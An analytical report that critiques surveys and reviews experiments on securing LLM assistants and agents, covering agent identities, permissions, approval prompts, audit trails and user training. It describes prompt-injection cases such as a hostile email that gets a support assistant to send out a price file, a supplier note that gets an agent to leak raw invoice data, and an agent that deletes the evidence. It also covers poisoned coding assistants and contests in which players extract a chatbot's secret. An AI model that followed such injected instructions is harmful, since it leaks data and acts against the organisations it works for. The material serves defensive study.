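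Survey figures on AI policies are also hard to compare. IANS found that 66% of CISOs had a dedicated AI policy, while 37% of Darktrace's respondents reported a formal one, down from 45% a year earlier. Darktrace calls the decrease worrisome. But companies seldom abolish a security policy, so the decrease more likely reflects a different set of companies answering, or respondents becoming stricter about what counts as formal.

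### Old tools for a new kind of system

Zeltser and Yu found that organisations most often secured AI with general-purpose security tools and processes they already had. Features built into AI and cloud services came second, controls developed in-house third, and products made specifically for AI security last. Zeltser was surprised that these products came last, given how many there are. Darktrace's results fit this order, since access controls and data loss prevention, which are older than LLMs, were both more common than prompt filtering.

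There is a good case for relying on conventional security tools. The company that received the email about the late invoice could have used its existing account system to set up a read-only mail login, and an ordinary mail server to block attachments to unknown addresses. Neither measure has to recognise the attack, whereas an AI-specific filter does. Elliot Ward, a researcher at the security company Snyk, told Lakera in 2024 that his main concern was traditional web vulnerabilities in the software around LLMs. His team had found flaws in leading LLM toolkits that let an attacker use ordinary prompt injections to run code on the machine. Fixing such flaws is familiar work for security engineers. A company with only one security engineer may also do better to configure a tool she understands than to buy another.

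The case for immaturity is that organizations can own a tool without having applied it to the new system. If the assistant runs under the clerk's account, a tool that looks for suspicious logins won't flag the assistant for opening the price file, because the clerk is allowed to open it. A conventional spam filter wouldn't block a polite sentence addressed to an assistant. Zeltser and Yu found the fewest dedicated controls on the parts that make agents work: the software connecting the model to its tools, the data passing through the agent, and the credentials it uses. Respondents named the data and the credentials most often as their worries. They would presumably have worried less if they had examined their existing tools and found them adequate.

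Organisations that hadn't settled who was accountable for AI security were about twice as likely as those where the CISO was accountable to have no dedicated control for any AI asset. Zeltser infers that many of them hadn't yet made a deliberate decision. The group was small, but his reading is plausible.

Zeltser defines a "dedicated" control as one set up specifically for that asset, so a company whose general least-privilege rule already covers its assistant's credentials might truthfully report no dedicated control for them. According to Zeltser's introduction to the grid behind the survey, the grid also leaves out any asset that traditional security handles well enough, so its categories are based on the assumption that AI needs something extra.

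The old tools look like a sound choice for AI-generated code, at least where the code passes through the checks that a company applies to all its software. Zeltser warns that employees outside engineering now generate code that never reaches those checks. Using the old tools for agents looks more like a sign of immaturity, because the respondents' own worries are reasons not to rely on them. The survey could settle more of this if it included a question about whether anyone had tested the existing tool against an attack on the AI system it was meant to protect.

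### How mixing two kinds of attack changes an answer

Darktrace has asked for three years whether organisations are adequately prepared to defend against AI-driven threats. It reports that 60% of respondents said no in 2024, 45% in 2025 and 46% in 2026. The question is mainly about attackers who use AI, rather than about securing an application such as a support assistant. The biggest worries Darktrace reports alongside it include personalised phishing (50%) and fraud with faked voices (40%).

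Darktrace's 46% figure comes from a question about AI-driven threats, so it doesn't measure how well companies protect their own LLM applications. A company with excellent phishing defences should answer that it is prepared for AI-driven threats, even if its assistant can open any file and send it anywhere. A company whose staff fall for every well-written phishing email should answer that it is unprepared, even if its assistant has only a read-only login. Both answers would be reversed if Darktrace had asked about attacks on the companies' AI systems.

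Cobalt's survey option "Generative AI related attacks and threats" covers both attacks that use generative AI and attacks on it, so readers cannot separate the responses about each. Darktrace reduces this ambiguity by putting its questions about companies' own AI in a separate chapter.

Another weakness of the series is that its total depends on the mix of countries in the sample. In 2026, 77% of respondents in Japan felt unprepared, compared with 21% in Brazil. If respondents from Japan replaced respondents from Brazil in 5% of the sample, the total would rise by nearly three points even if opinion in each country stayed the same. That is more than the change from 2025 to 2026, which Darktrace describes as stalled progress.

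### What a margin of error does not cover

Suppose a poll of 400 companies finds that 50% restrict what their AI assistants can do. If the pollster chose the companies at random and they all answered, the margin of error follows from a standard formula:

- 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points

In about 95 of 100 such polls, the result would be within 5 points of the true share. A reader could reasonably conclude that this share is between 45% and 55%.

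Suppose the 400 are volunteers, and companies that restrict their assistants are twice as likely to take part, perhaps because their security chiefs are more interested in the subject. A true share of one third would then produce the same 50%. Among 600 companies, 200 restrict their assistants and 400 don't. If all 200 that do and half of those that don't respond, the pollster gets 200 of each. The estimate is 17 points too high, more than three times the margin of error. Surveying 40,000 volunteers would reduce the calculated margin to half a point but wouldn't correct the estimate.

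A pollster who knows how the volunteers differ from other companies can correct for the difference by weighting, as DSIT did for business size. But no official list records which companies are interested in AI security. Lakera, which ran the smallest of these surveys, is the most candid about its limits and says that its 2025 results are unweighted and don't represent the global market.

Even with random sampling, the margin of error is large once a survey splits its respondents into small groups. Lakera contrasts the fears of five occupational groups, which would have about 37 members each if they were equal in size. A result near 50% in a group that size would have a margin of error of 16 points. Cobalt says that security teams in education may be overestimating how secure they are, but its percentages for the sector are 100%, 100%, 67% and 33%, which is what three respondents would produce.

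### What a sponsor can do without inventing anything

Companies that sell security have a reason to make security problems look common. They can do this without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and which half of an answer to put in the headline. Lakera's 2024 headline featured the 95% of respondents who were not highly confident, and the company went on to recommend a new approach to security, which it sells. Cobalt stressed the third who don't test, though its report also gives the 66% who do, and recommended partnering with an offensive security expert. This advice may be sound even though it also serves the companies' business interests.

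Some questions push respondents towards an answer. Cobalt asked about a "strategic pause" to strengthen defences against AI-driven threats. In 2025, 48% wanted one and 52% thought they could defend themselves effectively without it. These shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had only two choices. A security manager who doubted her defences but didn't want to stop the company's AI projects would have had to either ask for a pause or say she could defend the company without one. By 2026, 61% wanted a pause. Cobalt's announcement, reproduced in TechIntelPro's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026), calls the wish unrealistic because 97% were adding AI to their software and services.

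A survey's results can depend more on how it defines a control than on anything else. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports on a survey by SandboxAQ, another company with a cybersecurity business. A few months later, only 4% of Darktrace's respondents said they had no controls against the risks of generative AI. Organisations can't have gone from 6% protected to about 96% protected in that time. Darktrace counted ordinary measures, including a managed web browser and a ban on public AI tools, so SandboxAQ must have used a much stricter definition.

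Questions about attacks vary just as much. Palo Alto Networks' *Where Cloud Security Stands Today and Where AI Breaks It* (2025) reports that 99% of organisations had experienced at least one attack on their AI systems within a year. In Lakera's 2025 poll, 15% reported a security incident involving generative AI. Failed attacks may not count as incidents, which may explain much of the difference. But neither figure can include failed attacks that nobody noticed, so the 99% also implies that nearly every organisation detected at least one attack.

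### What these surveys are good for

Comparisons between groups within a single survey are more reliable than its totals, provided the groups joined in much the same way. In 2026, SANS Institute asked leaders and practitioners the same question, and 50% of leaders and 36% of practitioners reported a formal AI risk management programme. Cobalt found a wider split, with 57% of leaders but 15% of practitioners saying their organisations consistently met deadlines for fixing security flaws. Either the leaders are too optimistic or the practitioners don't know about everything their organisations do. Either way, a panel made up mostly of leaders, like Darktrace's, will probably report more protection than the people who operate it would.

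Repeating a question in a later survey is also useful if respondents are recruited the same way. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) again draws on 450 leaders and practitioners, and Emerald Research ran the survey in both years. The 13-point rise in support for a pause is about twice what chance would produce between two random samples of that size. The kind of security staff Emerald can reach probably became more uneasy, even if few of them expected a pause.

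Survey results deserve more trust when they don't help the sponsor. For example, Darktrace would benefit if customers thought their existing tools were useless against AI risks, but it reported that most respondents had used such tools against those risks and that very few had no defenses.

A biased sample can also set a rough upper limit when the direction of the bias is clear. People who volunteer for a survey on AI security probably work at organisations that take it more seriously than most. Only 34% of Darktrace's respondents filtered prompts or otherwise controlled inputs and outputs, so the share among all companies using LLMs is unlikely to be higher. The same reasoning applies to Lakera's 2024 figure of 22% for threat modelling, though it is now more than two years old. The reasoning doesn't work for fears, because people who worry about a threat are also more likely to answer questions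 about it.

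## Surveys on AI agents and the controls placed on them

An AI agent can do much of a clerk's work without the controls a company places on a clerk. Five practices would supply them: a separate identity for each agent, narrow permissions, a check at the moment of action, an audit trail, and the retirement of agents that nobody uses any more. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the American agencies CISA and NSA, together with allied agencies, have already warned organisations against giving agents broad access and urged them to keep agents' activity visible.

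Several surveys from 2026 show how many organisations say they follow these practices. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes good security in cloud computing, ran two of them online in January. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports one, and *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the other. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran the survey behind Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*, and Wakefield Research polled IT and security leaders for Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (2026). The trade publication Help Net Security covered two more surveys, one in October in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) and one in November in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026).

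| Survey | Respondents | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security, which sells identity security for agents |
| Baron | 228 IT and security professionals | Aembit, which sells access management for agents |
| Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | Cequence, which sells protection for applications and agents |
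| Rubrik Zero Labs | 1,625 IT and security leaders | Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery |
| Zorz | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Probably Illumio, a security vendor |
| Pogorelec | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Probably Avanade, a consultancy |

The last two sponsors are guesses based on whose executives the articles quote. Token and Aembit helped write the questionnaires they paid for, so the usual cautions about sponsored surveys fully apply.

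### An identity for each agent

If the support assistant uses the clerk's login, the company's records will show that the clerk sent out the price file. In Baron's survey, 31% of organisations let agents act under a person's identity, 43% ran them on shared or generic service accounts (software logins that several programs may use at once), 52% used the identity of an application or workload, and 36% gave an agent its own dedicated identity. Organisations can do more than one of these, so the share with at least some agents on a shared account or a person's login could be from 43% to 74%.

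The 43% is a share of organisations, not agents, so it can't show whether most agents borrow an identity, as Baron concludes. A company with two hundred properly registered agents and one on a shared account could be included in it.

EMA's results look much better. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 54.5% of respondents required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule, 32.2% had the rule but enforced it unevenly, and only 3% said that agents shared or inherited credentials. This 3% and Baron's 43% can both be right, because EMA apparently asked for one answer about the organisation's rule, while Baron's respondents could name every arrangement in use. The 32.2% who enforced the rule unevenly presumably also have some agents on shared accounts.

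### Narrow permissions

The most quoted result on agents comes from EMA's survey, in which 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said that new agents received just the access their task required. TechInformed confirms that both answers come from the same sample, so at least 61% of respondents were confident but did not say that their new agents were limited in this way.

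- Confident without limiting new agents: at least 94% − 33% = 61%

The share can't be above 67% either, because that is the total share of organisations that don't limit new agents. It therefore represents between 124 and 136 of the 202 organisations in the sample.

Some of those organisations have reason for their confidence. The 94% includes people who were only "somewhat" confident, and 38% of the sample gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. Someone who removed a dozen unneeded permissions last month can reasonably be somewhat confident today. Until the first review, however, an agent can open files it doesn't need, such as a price file.

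Baron found nearly the opposite opinion, with 74% agreeing that agents often receive more access than they need. The two surveys had different respondents, and their wording may also explain why both figures are so high. EMA asked about respondents' own agents, while Baron's statement can be read as being about agents in general.

Organisations also differ in where an agent's permissions come from. In Baron's survey, 18% based access on the agent's own permissions, 25% on predefined rules and 23% on the permissions of the person making the request, while 16% didn't know how their organisation decided. Baron treats using the requester's permissions as a source of excess access, and it can be, since a finance director's assistant could open everything the director can. But it can also limit access. If a junior clerk asks a shared assistant for a colleague's salary, the assistant should use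 the clerk's permissions.

Zorz reports that most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But when they had to name their two main controls, about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Guardrails, meaning instructions and constraints built into the AI itself, were near the top. The true share of companies with defined permissions is probably higher than a quarter, since a company could have them without naming them in its top two. Ranking guardrails above permissions is still worrying, because a hostile email works by getting the model to disregard its instructions.

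The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting LLMs to outside tools and data, also extends what agents can reach. According to Global Security Mag, 14% of EMA's respondents let agents connect through it without restriction. *Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026) reports that 56.4% limited connections to an approved list. About half of this group, or roughly 28% of the whole sample, had a dedicated team that regularly maintained the list.

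### A check at the moment of action

Permissions set in advance are coarse. A support agent may need permission to issue refunds, but Dasher, a marketing executive at Cequence, points out that this permission doesn't show whether several hundred refunds are part of its task. A check made just before each action covers the details of that request, such as the file, the address or the amount of money involved.

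TechInformed reports that 34% of EMA's respondents evaluated authorisation when an agent attempted a specific action. Baron found that 32% of organisations used runtime checks on sensitive actions. The questions and samples differ, so the similar results only modestly support a figure of about a third. However, 53% of Baron's respondents used human approval, which is also a check at the moment of action.

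The size of the implementation gap depends on which control is counted. In Baron's survey, 81% agreed that prompt manipulation could make an agent reveal credentials, which is one of the clearest measures of awareness in any of these surveys. That is 49 percentage points more than the share using runtime checks and 28 points more than the share using human approval. These gaps are reliable only if the same people answered all three questions, which is uncertain because Baron doesn't report how many answered each one, and 18% of respondents said their organisations used no agents.

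The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also asked what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. Among respondents, 38% required human approval, 24% required a log entry and 11% blocked the action automatically.

In Zorz's article, 70% of respondents now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only 13% of organisations in the Token-funded survey ran agents fully autonomously, but 53% let them act alone on low-risk tasks. How much these agents can do alone depends on what each organisation considers low risk, which at most companies would probably include answering a customer's email.

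A missing check matters more when the damage is hard to stop or reverse. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 32.2% of EMA's respondents could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Rubrik Zero Labs found that 88% of its 1,625 respondents wanted a way to undo a single action by an agent and that none had one. The second finding is hard to believe, since programmers have long been able to reverse a change to code, whoever or whatever made it. Perhaps respondents had no good way to report this in the questionnaire. Rubrik's press release, which ITWeb carried, changed the result to 88% lacking the ability. An undo function could not recall an email that an agent had already sent.

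In one survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), 65% had an agent-related incident within a year. In EMA's survey, 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, and more than half of those had caught it before it did material harm. These two figures measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. In another CSA survey, 47% had a security incident involving an agent in the past year.

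### An audit trail

If a company's price file turns up at a competitor after an AI assistant acted on an email about a late invoice, the mail log can show that the assistant sent the file. An audit trail should also link that action to the email. According to Rubrik Zero Labs, such a record must, among other things, let people reconstruct what the agent did, find out why, and see which data and tools it used.

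How many organisations can do this depends heavily on the strength of the wording.

| What respondents claimed | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility into how AI systems access data and systems | 84% | Zorz |
| Complete or strong oversight of agents | 80% | Rubrik Zero Labs |
| High confidence in their visibility into agents | 68% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| An easy and complete record of one agent's last 30 days | At most 54% | TechInformed, on EMA's survey |
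| The ability to see and audit every action | 49% | Zorz |
| A very clear distinction between agents' actions and people's | 32% | Baron |
| Complete oversight of agents | 23% | Rubrik Zero Labs |

Comparisons down the whole table are loose because the figures come from five different samples, but the same drop appears within single surveys. If all 1,100 people in Zorz's article answered both questions, at least 35% (84 − 49) claimed visibility but could not audit every action. Rubrik's press release gives only the 23%, while the report behind it also gives the 80% and calls these figures "undoubtedly high".

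Baron's summary, by contrast, overstates the problem. It says that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's, but that figure includes everyone who didn't answer "very clearly", even those who could distinguish them fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or to whoever triggered it.

### Retiring agents, including the unknown ones

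Organisations appear to manage AI agents better at the start of their use than at the end. An agent built for a trial may still have access to a mailbox months later, when its builder has moved to another job. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey that Token funded, 68% reviewed agents' permissions and 59% clearly documented their purpose, but 21% had a formal process for retiring agents and 19% were highly confident that they fully retired them. In another of the Alliance's surveys, 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, SecurityBrief reports.

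Cequence warns that abandoned trials of agentic AI leave working credentials behind, which is a reasonable concern. It says that 31% of agentic AI pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, but the figure seems to be a share of respondents, not pilots. According to TechInformed, EMA asked what had happened to most of the pilots that never reached production, and 19% of respondents said paused and 12% said discontinued or abandoned. These answers are not enough to calculate a share of pilots.

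Credentials that expire quickly would make a forgotten agent less dangerous, since its access would lapse unless something renewed it. In Baron's survey, 20% of organisations renewed agents' credentials continuously or at each use, 9% rarely or never did, and 33% of respondents didn't know.

In the Token-funded survey, 82% of respondents had discovered at least one AI agent or automated workflow they hadn't known about in the past year, and 41% had done so several times. Yet 68% were highly confident in their visibility into agents. Both figures come from the same survey, according to *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*, an article for Token (Simko, 2026), and neither Simko nor the CSA reports that either figure covers only some of the respondents. If all 418 people answered both questions, some of those who were highly confident must also have discovered an unknown agent or workflow, because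 the two percentages add up to more than 100%.

- Confident and surprised: at least 68% + 82% − 100% = 50%

The overlap is exactly half only if every organisation that lacked confidence had also found an unknown agent. If the two answers were unrelated, it would be about 56%.

Half of these organisations were thus confident about their visibility although they had missed an agent within the year. These answers may be consistent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) suggests that they see enough for daily operations but not enough to be sure that every agent is under control. Good visibility also helps companies find unknown agents. A company that buys a discovery tool and finds several agents has good reason to feel better informed, while a company with no means of looking would find none and count among the other 18%. The CSA's press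 release claims in its headline that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, although these enterprises had already discovered the agents they reported.

The unknown "agents" may also include fairly simple programs, since the question covered automated workflows and the unknown agents were most often found in internal automation and scripts (51%).

### Who answers for an agent

Divided ownership is a popular explanation for why people are more confident in their control over AI agents than they should be. For example, a developer might choose a support assistant's mail plugin, the IT department create its account, the head of support ask for automatic replies and the security team write the policy. Each can be confident because they assume someone else has checked the permissions.

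Baron asked who primarily decides how agents log in and what they can access, and who is responsible when an agent does something unintended.

| | Decides on access | Responsible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 28% | 28%, with IT |
| Development or engineering | 21% | 25% |
| IT | 19% | (with security) |
| Identity and access team | 9% | – |
| Business or product owner | – | 18% |
| The user who started the agent | – | 6% |
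| Shared by several teams | – | 9% |
| No clear owner | 9% | – |
| Unsure | – | 15% |

When asked who owns agents' access and who is responsible afterwards, 77% named one team or person on each question. Only 9% reported no clear owner of access, and 24% said that responsibility afterwards was shared or that they were unsure. These figures don't support Baron's conclusion that no single team owns agents' access, or the claim in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* that at most companies nobody knows who does. They show that different companies give the job to different teams, and each of those companies may have a clear owner.

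Those 24% can't explain most of the missing enforcement. If the same share held among EMA's respondents, and if every organisation with shared or uncertain responsibility failed to limit its new agents, they would account for 24 of the 67 percentage points that don't limit them. The other 43 points would come from organisations with a named owner. (This borrows a share from one sample for another, so it is a rough guide.)

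Ownership could still matter in a way these questions don't measure. The team that grants access may not be the one that gets the blame, and Baron doesn't report how often they are the same team. Zeltser and Yu's comparison of organisations with and without settled accountability is better evidence that ownership matters. Outside the security team, Pogorelec reports that 37% of business managers said AI had confused who owns a decision. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio told Zorz that ownership should be divided, with the business leader who approved an agent owning the outcome and the chief information security officer owning the limits on the agent.

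Effort explains some of the rest. Nandakumara argues that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. In Baron's survey, 20% said that setting up and maintaining login and credentials for a typical agent takes four to ten days, and 7% said it takes longer. An engineer can connect an agent to an existing shared account in much less time. EMA's Christopher Steffen, quoted by Global Security Mag, says the gap "isn't a lack of awareness", because most organisations have policies and trust them. He thinks they lack enforcement when an agent acts.

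### Early deployments

All these figures can be read more forgivingly, because many respondents were describing systems they had only just built. Broad access at the start can be a deliberate choice, since a team often can't tell which permissions an agent needs until it has watched the agent work. EMA's sample included organisations that were only evaluating agents, and 31% were still turning prototypes into production systems. In a Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) survey for Strata Identity, 21% kept a real-time registry of their agents and another 32% planned to build one within a year. The CSA calls this a "time-to-trust" phase. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders and found that 21% had a mature governance model for agents, which is about what one would expect of a technology this new.

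If this reading is right, the share who limit new agents should rise from 33% over the next year or two, even if what people know changes little.

The respondents' own expectations make that less likely. In Rubrik's survey, 86% thought that the spread of agents would outpace their company's security guardrails within a year, and 52% expected it within six months. Since 80% also claimed strong or complete oversight, at least 66% seem to think that agents are under control now but won't be in a year. Those two answers are consistent, although Rubrik sees a disconnect between them. Respondents may tighten their controls and still fall behind. The 70% in Zorz's article who had dropped approvals within the past year had loosened control, at least on that measure. Nandakumara says that organisations put off locking an agent down until they understand it better and "that day rarely comes", though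 his employer sells a way to lock things down.

The research firm Gartner raises a third possibility, that companies might withdraw agents instead of tightening the controls on them. TechRadar's *Lack of AI governance could force 40% of enterprises to roll back* covers Gartner's forecast for 2027.

A survey could test whether teams tighten agents' access as they learn by asking for each agent's permissions at launch and today, and comparing agents that have run for a year with agents launched last month. More questions about confidence wouldn't settle this. If teams do tighten access, the older agents should have lost permissions. If the older agents have gained permissions, because each new task needed another folder and nobody removed access to the last one, the newness of agents is a poor excuse for their broad access.

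## Experiments and exercises with developers and security staff

Developers who say in surveys that they check AI-generated code may be describing what they intend to do more than what they actually do. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) observed how developers responded to insecure code suggestions. They asked 76 freelancers to write code for storing users' passwords and divided them among four conditions. In three of the conditions, the freelancers used a ChatGPT-like assistant that had been manipulated to suggest MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords that lets anyone who steals the database guess them quickly.

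The researchers also tested three ways of making people more careful: prompts about security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and password guidelines from OWASP and NIST. These improved awareness, but 32% of the freelancers warned that the suggestion was insecure still accepted a weak one. They mistook it for secure code, often confidently. If the four groups were equal in size and only one received the warning, the 32% would be 6 out of 19 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 57%.

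This is a test of trust in an AI's output, not of defence against prompt injection.

For *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (2026), Yardim, Serafini and colleagues gave a similar password task to 21 computer science students in a laboratory and 80 freelancers online. They randomly assigned participants to receive no special instruction, an instruction to use an AI tool, an instruction to store the password securely, or both. Many participants used AI without being told to, and they often neglected security unless the task asked for it. Among the freelancers, the one-sentence security instruction significantly improved the code, and adding the instruction to use AI did not weaken the effect.

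Freelancers who used AI with security in mind scored higher than those who used no AI, though some of them chose whether to use it, so the tool may not explain the whole difference. This result is more consistent with the other experiment than it seems, because many people in both studies accepted what the assistant gave them. The 2025 experiment used a rigged assistant, while the later study used genuine ones. An earlier laboratory study of 30 professional developers, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* by Oh and colleagues (2023), likewise found that the assistant strongly influenced how secure the code was.

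### Noticing a hijacked agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had already compromised. Each participant did three of nine realistic jobs, such as choosing the best candidate from a pile of CVs. In one job, a hostile email made a mail agent reply with private information and delete the evidence, which is similar to the support desk's case. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual.

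With only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% of participants said they had noticed something odd or were unsure. The figure rose to 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted people when the output looked suspicious. Some participants took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected and trusted it more.

The paper's best-known figure, that only 2.7% correctly identified the attack, is less certain. The paper applies it to all participants in one place, but elsewhere only to those who saw the disclaimer, and gives 17.2% for those who saw the interrupting alert. The group sizes are also inconsistent, with 101, 103 and 99 people in the methods section but 183, 60 and 60 in the results. If the second set is right, the groups were not balanced, contrary to the paper's description, and the comparison between warnings is weaker than it looks.

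People with advanced IT or coding expertise noticed slightly less than others under all three warnings. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox", but chance could easily produce differences of between 3 and 4 points in groups this small. The safer conclusion is that technical experience did not visibly help.

### Approving one action at a time

With an approval prompt, people at least know that they have a decision to make. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found such prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products it examined.

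An approval prompt about one action can leave out what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection in a supplier's note gets the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so a clerk who reads the prompt carefully has no reason to refuse.

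The researchers divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different approval screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
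| Details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information, and it is unclear whether reorganising the same information helped further. After statistical adjustment, the last screen led to 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% credible interval (roughly, the range of plausible values) runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

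Real clerks would probably do worse, because far fewer than half of their requests will be hostile. If one request in a thousand were hostile and the rates for the best screen still applied, a clerk would refuse about 142 legitimate requests and have a 76% chance of stopping the hostile one. Her colleagues would complain long before she had refused that many, and she would learn to approve requests by default.

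Hossain and colleagues also let the monitoring software behind that screen block actions by itself. In tests with one agent, the share of unsafe effects that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the blocking slightly disrupted legitimate work. These tests used no human reviewers, so the 5.0% isn't directly comparable with the 24.2%. But if software can detect a forbidden transfer, there is little reason for it to wait for the clerk's decision before blocking it.

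Letting people set rules in advance could spare them some prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only the actions that a model had not already allowed. The third wrote four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

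People who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, compared with about 40% for people who wrote rules. The rules alone allowed few excessive actions. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

Perhaps people who had written rules felt that the dangerous part was over. But the groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan assigned participants randomly at first and later recruited more people only for the group with rules. The 20-point difference from the group that approved everything remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but the smaller difference from the group with the model's help did not. "Overreach" also included phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly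 everyone approved and many travellers would appreciate. The experiment had no attacker, so it is better evidence of how people supervise an overeager agent than of how they supervise a hijacked one.

Sessions in both experiments were short, about 20 minutes for Hossain and 11 for Yan, so people had little time to tire of prompts. Reports from real use suggest what happens later. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, approval was automatic, sometimes because users had accepted the risk of a mode that allows everything rather than face hundreds of prompts per session. Another problem, in 31 reports, was that the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The reports can't show how often approval fails, since people rarely report prompts that worked.

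### Getting a chatbot to reveal its secret

Public exercises usually have the player act as the attacker. Help Net Security's *Are developers giving enough thought to prompt injection threats when building code?* (2023) describes one in which more than 20,000 people tried to persuade a chatbot to reveal a password, and most succeeded. The exercise's makers wrote the article and recommend this sort of training.

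That success shows that the chatbot could not protect its password from persistent strangers. Playing the game also demonstrates vividly that prompt injection requires no code. But players need only one attempt to work, while a defender has to stop them all, and players never have to decide whether the password should have been in the prompt.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which teams built defences for a chatbot whose instructions contained a secret. Of the 163 teams that registered, 39 submitted a total of 72 defences. The organisers accepted 44 after checking that the chatbot could still do ordinary tasks, because a chatbot that refuses every request is secure but useless. Attackers extracted the secret in only 4% of their 137,063 conversations with the defended chatbots,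 but they broke every defence at least once.

The rules let defenders write instructions, add a filter in ordinary code and add a second filter that used an LLM, but the secret had to stay where the model could access it. Defenders therefore got good practice at filtering, but not at limiting what a model can access when an attack succeeds.

Attack skill may still help a defender. Two of the three teams with the best defences were also among the three best attackers. But they were the strongest competitors in a field of enthusiasts, so their results are weak evidence about the typical player, who casually tries to get a model to reveal a password.

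### What training has changed

Schools and employers mostly want to know whether people behave more safely after a course, but testing what they can say is much easier. *Thinking Before Prompting* (Nizamani, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a computer science course at Virginia Tech that included several weeks of material on LLM risks. Students answered the same open-ended question about security concerns at the beginning and end of the semester. Of the 272 who answered both times, 244 let the researchers use their answers.

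One researcher drew up 13 categories of concern with help from LLMs. Two researchers then sorted all the answers independently, added four categories and settled their disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often they agreed before the discussion, so it is hard to tell how far the results depend on their judgement.

Prompt injection and hallucination appeared only in the later answers, and fewer students said they didn't know. The students had learned something, though perhaps mainly vocabulary. One student who named prompt injection also wrote that being open source makes LLMs vulnerable to cyberattacks. General ethical concerns became less common, but each answer could count towards only two categories, so a new concern could replace an old one in the count.

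The evaluation had no control group, such as a similar class without the security material, so it is unclear how much the teaching added. Students who use LLMs for a semester might well pick up the term "prompt injection" without a lecture on it. Nizamani and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on what students reported and don't know whether the change lasted.

In the classroom study *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), the instructor gives students a poisoned coding assistant without telling them it is poisoned, and records whether they reject its bad suggestions. Students then receive a report on their code and an optional survey about their awareness. The behavioural test comes before this feedback, and the survey can show only what students think they have learned. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (2025) describes exercises based on OWASP's list, including one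 in which a planted document makes an agent run an unauthorised command. This exercise is much more relevant than guessing a password for a developer who will later connect an assistant to a mailbox.

Li and colleagues think their experiment could also serve as training, a "security flight simulator". More than 90% of participants who noticed an attack under the two stronger warnings said they would be more cautious in future. But most participants did not notice an attack, and those who did had been more sceptical of AI from the start.

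| Study | What it recorded | When |
|---|---|---|
| Nizamani and colleagues | Knowledge, in students' own words | At the end of the semester |
| Li and colleagues | Intended caution | Right after a session of about 40 minutes |
| Naiakshina and colleagues | Conduct and awareness | During one programming task |
| Yardim and colleagues | Conduct | During one programming task, which took the students up to 6 hours 48 minutes |
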